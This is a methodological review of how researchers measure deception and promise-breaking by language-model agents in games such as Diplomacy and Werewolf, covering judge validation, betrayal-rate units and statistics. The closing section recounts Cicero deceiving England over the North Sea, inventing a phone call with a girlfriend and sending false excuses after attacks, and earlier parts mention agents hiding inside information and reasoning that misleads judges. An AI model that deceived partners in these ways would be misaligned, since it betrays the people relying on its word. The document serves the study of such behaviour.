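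A negative share of lies is impossible. Sampling error could explain part of the negative estimate, because the judge is so weak that the formula divides by about 0.1, which multiplies any error by about ten. But most likely, Llama's error rates didn't carry over from one set of Diplomacy games to another, and it raised fewer false alarms in the second collection, where the players and conversations were different.

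This matters most when a study compares agents. In an invented example, a judge checks 500 promises from each of two models and flags 200 as broken for each. Overall, its precision and recall are both 0.80, so the corrected rate is 40% for both models. But suppose that its errors differ between them:

| | Flagged | Precision | Recall | True broken promises | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 240 | 48% |
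| Model B | 200 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 160 | 32% |
| Both together | 400 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 400 | 40% |

Model A breaks 50% more promises than model B, but neither the raw counts nor the corrected ones show this difference. The judge's errors could easily differ between the two models enough to hide it. If model B makes many conditional promises, a judge that ignores the conditions will count too many of them as broken. If model A puts its promises in long, polite paragraphs, the judge will miss more of them.

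Some researchers avoid model judges for this kind of reason. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) studied language models playing Werewolf, a game in which a few players secretly work against the rest. They call language-model judges "contested", so they read the logs themselves, looking for phrases the models used only to reveal a role or report how they had used a special power. They accept that this misses some cases and don't treat their counts as true frequencies. They assume the bias is the same in every setting, which would make comparisons between settings valid even though the individual counts are wrong.

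The assumption is reasonable, since they found that each model used very consistent wording and they went through the logs for every role, goal and model, but it could still be wrong. The Seer, a player who can learn others' roles, revealed its own role in 36% of its statements when it played for its team and in 20% when it cared only about surviving. A Seer that wants to survive has a reason to hint at its role instead of stating it. A list of fixed phrases would miss those hints, so part of the drop could come from the method. Any comparison of betrayal rates between agents depends on the same assumption, whether a person, a program or a language model does the labelling.

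### How researchers tested their judges in 2026

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) has one of the more careful designs. In its game, four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it, and the fourth is a "death room" where agents lose points. Only one agent knows which room that is, and it can warn the others, stay silent or send another agent in.

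Casey and colleagues have three models from different companies (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Muse Spark 1.3 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro) judge each message by answering narrow questions, such as which rooms it mentions and whether it calls one of them dangerous, rather than asking them whether the agent deceived anyone. The judges aren't told who the informed agent is, which room is deadly or how the game ended. A program then combines each judge's answers with the game record and puts the agent's behaviour into one of eight categories, such as "disclosed", "lured" or "withheld". The final category is the majority of the three results.

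This division of labour would suit Diplomacy. A judge could turn each promise into an order, and a program could look up the orders, the map and whether any condition was met. Anyone who disputed a label could then see whether the judge had misread a message or the rule was at fault. Casey and colleagues also keep the agents' private thoughts out of the classification. This is sensible because *Gaming the Judge* (2026) shows that an agent's reasoning can mislead a judge that reads it.

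All three judges led to the same category in 346 of 392 games (88%). This is better evidence than one model agreeing with itself, because models from different companies are less likely to share quirks, but it still measures consistency, not validity. To test validity, three people classified the agent's behaviour in 24 of the games. They matched the automated result in 18, 20 and 23 games (kappas of 0.67, 0.78 and 0.95).

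With only 24 games, a match in 20 is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 64% to 93%. The people didn't always agree with each other either. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters, was 0.71, which by convention supports only tentative conclusions. Most disagreements with the program concerned two points in its rules. One was whether the informed agent had proposed a plan that sent someone to the death room or had only gone along with it. The other was whether such an act still counts if the agent gives a warning later. Similar questions would come up in Diplomacy, where one player often proposes an attack and another just agrees.

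The sample includes only three games for each informed model, far too few to estimate the judges' errors for each model separately. This hardly matters for the largest differences. GPT-5.6 Terra was deceptive in 6% of its games and Claude Opus 5 in all of them, and no plausible labelling error could produce a gap that large. But a difference of ten percentage points between two models would be much less certain.

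Other studies from the same year used more items, stricter standards, or easier questions. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests whether agents lie in conversation when their incentives conflict. *Lies We Can See* (2026) covers agents in a simulated social game, where they can deceive through actions as well as words. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), agents trade on inside information and may hide it afterwards. The table shows how well the judge in each study agreed with people.

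| Study | Human check | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | Three people, 24 games | Kappa 0.67 to 0.95 |
| *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* | Two people, 60 items | Kappa 0.815 |
| *Lies We Can See* | Two people, 48 game logs | Kappa 0.709 |
| *When Agents Collude* | One person, 700 records of agents' behaviour | 100% raw agreement |

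The perfect score in the last row is the least informative. The person and the judge had to decide whether an agent had made a particular trade, concealed the reason in its report and kept up the story when questioned. The person found no ambiguous cases, and in some groups all the records got the same label from both. Kappa is undefined for those groups because $p_e$ is 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Raw agreement is 100%, but a judge that gave every record that label without reading it would have scored the same. With a single annotator, we also can't tell whether a second person would have agreed. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), which does study promises, has a similar weakness because one of its authors labelled the whole validation batch alone.

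In *Lies We Can See*, the judge agreed with people at a comparatively modest kappa of 0.709, but the two people agreed with each other at only 0.792. A judge can hardly be expected to match people much better than they match each other, so some of its disagreements with them may come from the task itself.

The conversation study in the second row had the strictest procedure. Its researchers set the standard in advance, which made it possible for a judge to fail. A judge had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70, and people could reject no more than 15% of its accusations. The researchers developed their grading prompt on 30 items and tested it on 30 others, which the annotators labelled only after the prompt was final. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed. People rejected 9.3% of GPT-5.1's accusations, though that share would rise if lies were rarer than in the test items.

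High overall agreement can also hide low agreement on particular topics or questions. For *DECOR* (2026), two experts labelled 600 scenarios for deception. Their kappa for the models' responses was 0.836 overall but only 0.554 for scenarios about education. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) simulates agents finding their way around New York while others try to mislead them. Three model judges largely agreed on whether an agent was heading efficiently for its destination, but their kappas for how susceptible it was to manipulation were between 0.127 and 0.302, so the researchers decided not to base any strong claims on that measure. If agreement varies as much between specific promises, such as "I will support you into Belgium", and vague ones, such as "I will stay out of your way", a single figure for all promises will understate agreement on the specific ones and overstate it on the vague ones.

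### What an adequate validation would contain

For a study like Duffy and colleagues', the reference labels should come from at least two people who know Diplomacy and work separately. They should see the conversation, the map and everyone's orders, but not the judge's labels or the name of the model that wrote the messages. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how well agents coordinate, followed a similar procedure. Its four experts didn't know which model they were reading, how it had scored or the judge's verdicts. On one of the four dimensions, the experts agreed poorly with each other (0.398), so a single expert would have been a much worse reference than the majority. The judge agreed quite well with the majority (0.707), probably because a majority evens out differences in how strict each person is.

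Human reviewers should also read messages in which the judge found no promise, because that is the only way to discover what it missed. Finding promises and checking whether players kept them should be tested separately. Even if the checking is perfect, missing half of the promises could make the measured betrayal rate badly wrong, because players may break the missed promises more or less often than the ones the judge found.

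The judges should come from several model families, preferably ones with no model playing in the games, because language models tend to favour their own writing. Where the judges disagree, a person should decide. Judges with the same prompt can agree and still be wrong, because they may all follow the same bad instruction, such as counting every "Let's" as a promise. On 600 responses, the monitor in *Confidently Deceptive* had kappas of 0.63, 0.60 and 0.39 with three other models, but the researchers point out that these figures don't measure accuracy, because nobody knows the true labels for those responses.

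A study that compares players needs the judge's error rates for each player and each type of promise. Estimating an error rate of about 20% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 60 labelled cases. Four models and four types of promise make 16 combinations, and each needs about 60 broken promises to measure how often the judge misses one and 60 kept promises to measure how often it raises a false alarm. That is about 1,900 promises, or 64 hours of labelling for each person at two minutes per promise.

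Some combinations would also need more games, since Mistral Small may have kept only about seven offensive promises across its eight games. A researcher who can't do all this could label fewer types of promise and publish the counts for each, so readers can see which comparisons the judge's errors could overturn.

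## Why do studies report such different betrayal rates?

Even with a perfect judge, two researchers could report very different betrayal rates for the same game. Suppose the players send 200 messages, which contain 40 promises. They break 12 of the promises, and their private plans show that they already intended to break 5 of those 12 when they made them. Dividing the 12 broken promises by the 200 messages gives a rate of 6%, and dividing them by the 40 promises gives 30%. Counting only the 5 promises that players planned to break from the start gives 5 out of 40, or 12.5%. If players stood to gain from breaking 20 of the promises, and broke 10 of those 20, the rate for those promises is 50%.

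### What the published rates count

The published studies also differ in the unit they use. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds another, the message that contains a promise. In its game, five agents each get 20 tokens per round, can announce how many they will put into a shared pool, and then contribute in private. Some versions add a manager that can punish or reward the others.

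| Unit counted | Study | Share broken |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Wongkamjan and colleagues | 0.57% to 0.76% for Cicero, 1.2% to 1.5% for people |
| Message that contains a promise | Seyedin and colleagues | 0% (GPT-4o) to 33.5% (Qwen Plus) |
| Promise | Duffy and colleagues | 35.2% to 51.2%, depending on the model |
| Agent-round | *When Agents Lie* | 0% to 98.6%, depending on the model and game |
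| Assigned announcement | Shi and colleagues | 29.4% to 68.2%, depending on the model |
| Opportunity to deviate | Shi and colleagues | 72.9% where a breach could help the agent without hurting the group, 38.4% where it could help the agent at the group's expense |

The rates per message are low partly because most messages contain no promise. Suppose Cicero made one checkable promise in every 50 messages to people. Its rate of 0.76% per message would then be 38% per promise, which is within the range Duffy and colleagues found for their four models. If it made one promise in every ten messages, the rate would be 7.6% per promise.

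In the staged games, every agent must announce an action every round, so the betrayal rate per agent-round is also the rate per promise. In Diplomacy, a player may make six promises in one phase and none in the next, so the two rates can differ.

Shi and colleagues also count opportunities because their games allow different kinds of breach. In Public Goods and Diner's Dilemma, every breach that benefits the model also hurts the group, while in Volunteer's Dilemma and El Farol Bar none does. Including El Farol Bar scenarios in the denominator would therefore make even a selfish model look more considerate.

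Their method of recording decisions also affects the betrayal rate. They put each scenario to a model five times and kept only the most common answer, which exaggerates whatever the model tends to do. In a game with two actions, a model that breaks its word 60% of the time would be recorded as breaking it about 68% of the time, and one that breaks it 20% of the time would be recorded as breaking it about 6% of the time.

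Studies also differ in how far an agent can depart from its promise before they count it as a breach. Seyedin and colleagues flag a contribution that differs from the announced amount by more than 5 tokens or 25%, so an agent that promises 16 tokens and gives 13 has kept its word. In *When Agents Lie*, a fisher that promises to catch three fish and catches four has broken its promise.

Even with the unit and threshold fixed, the rate depends on the rules of the game. In games without a manager, Seyedin and colleagues flagged 33.5% of Qwen Plus's promises when agents could send only public messages, and 20.3% when they could also send private ones. With a manager, the flagged share ranged from 13% to 33%, depending on how the agents got their manager. The paper's headline figure for Qwen, 13.3% of 143 explicit promises, is near the bottom of this range. GPT-4o broke none of its promises under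 the standard rules and 2.4% of them when punishment was anonymous.

### Keeping a promise by doing nothing

Passive or distant players keep promises of neutrality without trying. To find out how many promises a player would keep by accident, a researcher can compare them with orders from unrelated phases:

1. Take one promise, such as France's promise to England in spring 1903 to stay out of the English Channel.
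2. Find phases from other games, at about the same date, in which the same model played France, had a fleet next to the Channel and had promised nothing about it.
3. Check the promise against France's orders in those phases, as if France had made it there.
4. Do the same for every other promise and average the results for each type.

For a promise of support, the unrelated phases must have both units in the right places, or else the promised order would be impossible.

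Let $k$ be the share of promises that the model really kept, and $k_0$ the share that the unrelated orders "kept". We can then calculate

$$\frac{k-k_0}{1-k_0}$$

This has the same form as Cohen's kappa. It is 1 if the model keeps every promise and 0 if its promises don't help predict its orders. The figures below are invented.

| Type of promise | Kept | "Kept" by unrelated orders | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
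| Neutrality | 80% | 75% | 0.20 |
| Support | 30% | 2% | 0.29 |

This model's partners learn more about what it will do from its promises of support than from its promises of neutrality, because it almost never supports anyone it hasn't promised to support. By the usual measure, though, its promises of support are nearly useless, because it breaks 70% of them, compared with only 20% of its promises of neutrality.

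A model may promise what it was already going to do, so a positive score doesn't show that the promise influenced it. Players tend to promise neutrality where someone fears an attack, so the unrelated phases should contain similar threats, though the matching will still be imperfect. But the calculation requires no new games. Each model in Duffy and colleagues' count played France eight times, with up to 50 sets of movement orders per game, which gives up to 400 sets per model.

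For Shi and colleagues' staged games, the rules alone give the baseline, which is two thirds broken.

### Promises that last for years

Suppose France promises Germany in spring 1901 to stay out of Burgundy until the end of 1903. That covers six sets of movement orders. France stays out for the first five and enters on the sixth.

A checker like the one Duffy and colleagues use, which compares a promise only with orders from the same phase, counts one promise and no breach. If France repeats the promise every turn, the checker counts six promises and one breach, a rate of 17%. A researcher who follows the original promise to its end counts one promise, which France broke, so the rate is 100%.

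This makes a player look more reliable if it repeats its promises. A France that writes "still staying out of Burgundy!" every turn looks more reliable than one that promises once and breaks its word just as quickly. A checker can make the opposite error if it carries promises forward but doesn't close them after a breach. If France's army then sits in Burgundy for four turns, that might count as four betrayals, although France decided only once to break its word.

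It would be better to record each promise's start, end and any conditions, merge repetitions of the same promise, and count at most one breach per promise. Length still matters, because a promise that covers six turns gives a player six chances to break it. Researchers could therefore also report breaches per turn in which a promise was in force, which here is one in six. This rate can also include promises that were still in force when the game ended, because we know how long they lasted even though we don't know whether the player would have kept them to the end.

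Studies need a rule for when open-ended promises lapse. If France has promised Germany to keep Burgundy empty and Germany attacks France in 1902, most players would say that France no longer has to keep that promise.

### Eight games are not 600 promises

Mistral Small probably made about 600 promises in its eight games and broke about 46% of them. The 95% margin of error would be about 4 percentage points if those promises were independent, but they aren't. One quarrel with Germany can lead to a series of broken promises, and a France that gains a strong position early may need allies less for the rest of the game.

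The uncertainty should therefore come from how much the rate varies between games. Suppose the eight games had rates of 25%, 35%, 40%, 45%, 48%, 52%, 58% and 65%. (These are invented.) Their average is 46% and their standard deviation is 12.8 points, so the 95% interval is

$$46 \pm 2.36 \times \frac{12.8}{\sqrt{8}} = 46 \pm 10.7$$

or roughly 35% to 57%. The factor 2.36 is the usual one for eight observations. Collecting more promises from each game would hardly narrow this interval, but playing 32 games with the same spread would reduce the margin to under 5 points.

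If two models both varied this much, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 14 points. The two-point gap between Qwen3 and Mistral Small could then easily be due to chance. The 16-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2 would just exceed the margin, but it is slightly weaker evidence of a real difference because they are the lowest and highest of four models. Kimi K2's high average is somewhat more certain because its results were consistent from game to game.

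The same problem affects other studies. Seyedin and colleagues ran each setup five times with five agents and 20 rounds, which gives 500 agent-rounds but only five independent games. *When Agents Lie* does better, with 20 trials per condition and standard deviations calculated across trials. Wongkamjan and colleagues also calculate their error bars over games, but the bars show one standard deviation, which measures how much individual games vary. Dividing it by the square root of 24 (about 4.9) would give the standard error of the average. That would still slightly understate the uncertainty, because some people played in more than one game.

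### Was Cicero honest?

Researchers have disagreed about Cicero since 2022, partly because they make different kinds of claims. Bakhtin and colleagues call it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They built it to write messages that fit its current plan and added a filter to remove those that didn't. On a test set, the filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan, and they acknowledge that Cicero occasionally sent such messages.

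These measures apply to the moment of speaking, and much less held Cicero to its word afterwards. When it chose its orders, it looked for the set $a$ that maximised

$$u(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)$$

where $u(a)$ is how well Cicero expected to do with those orders and $\tau(a)$ is how likely a person would be to give them after the same conversations. The second term favours keeping agreements, insofar as people keep them. But $\lambda$ was only 0.003. If people were 100 times as likely to keep an agreement as to break it, keeping it would earn Cicero a bonus of about 0.014. Assuming that $u$ is a share of the final score, Cicero would break the agreement to gain one and a half percentage points.

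Because Cicero planned only the current turn, it kept no separate record of pacts from earlier years as commitments. A program like this can be a bad ally even if every promise matches its plan at the time.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, looked through transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that it was "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England against any invasion there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In later examples, Cicero agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and then proposed to Germany that they attack England, and when playing Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. After a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

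The claims in this dispute need different evidence.

| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" an ally (a member of its team, quoted by Park and colleagues) | One clear counterexample |
| Cicero was largely honest (Bakhtin and colleagues) | The share of all its messages that were honest |
| Cicero planned to deceive England (Park and colleagues) | One transcript, preferably with Cicero's logged intents |
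| Cicero systematically betrayed its allies (Park and colleagues) | The share of its alliances that it betrayed |
| Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people (Wongkamjan and colleagues) | A count for both, with similar detection errors |

The claim that Cicero would never intentionally backstab conflicts with the North Sea example. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it had already planned the attack with Germany when it reassured England. This is a strong argument, though Cicero's logged intents would be better evidence. Either way, England had a false belief about an ally that was preparing to attack.

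Cicero could have been "largely honest" and still produced these examples. It sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games, so even if 99% of them had been honest, about 53 would have been dishonest, many more than are listed here. A transcript can prove that an agent did something, but we can't work out how often it does so from a few chosen transcripts.

For the same reason, the examples can't support the claim that Cicero "systematically" betrayed its allies. The North Sea plot and the demilitarised zone also come from a single game, which Cicero won with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. To support that claim, Park and colleagues would have had to list every alliance Cicero made in the 40 games and count how many it betrayed.

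Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken commitments in later games and flagged fewer per message for Cicero than for people. This is compatible with everything Park and colleagues found in the transcripts, since Cicero may have betrayed some allies badly while people did so more often. Wongkamjan and colleagues' program also checks only promised moves in the current turn, so it would miss the invented girlfriend and probably the pact with Russia. Their count doesn't establish that Cicero was honest either, since the gap nearly disappears when we count per player instead of per message.

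A recollection in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how both sides could be partly right. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, recalls that it generally didn't lie about what it was doing. When it had decided to attack a player, it usually stopped writing to them, because it would generate honest messages about its plan and a filter would reject all of them on the grounds that sending them would hurt its position.

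Zijlstra says that on the next turn Cicero would quite often apologise for not having seen the player's message in time and claim that it would otherwise have changed its orders. He says this worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero didn't try it repeatedly on the same player. He suspects that Cicero picked up the excuse from human games, where people often say this after a silence. That is plausible, because the model that wrote Cicero's messages learned from dishonest turns too. Park and colleagues mention that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the data, but Bakhtin and colleagues used that subset, which left out the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, for a different model, the one that inferred what messages proposed.

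A rate of broken commitments per message misses this behaviour. A warning that Cicero doesn't send isn't counted in the numerator or the denominator, and a false excuse contains no promise to break. The silence may not be deceptive, since nobody has to announce an attack, but if Cicero had received the message, the excuse is a lie by all but the strictest definition.

Zijlstra worked on Cicero and is describing it from memory, without counts, so "generally" and "quite often" could cover a wide range of rates. His account fits the published design but not the North Sea example, in which Cicero kept talking to the player it was about to attack. A researcher with the timestamped messages could test his account by comparing how much Cicero wrote to players on the turns when it attacked them with how much it wrote to the same players on other turns. The excuses would be even easier to check, because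 Cicero recalculated its plan whenever a message arrived. If the player's message came in before the deadline, Cicero had already taken it into account.
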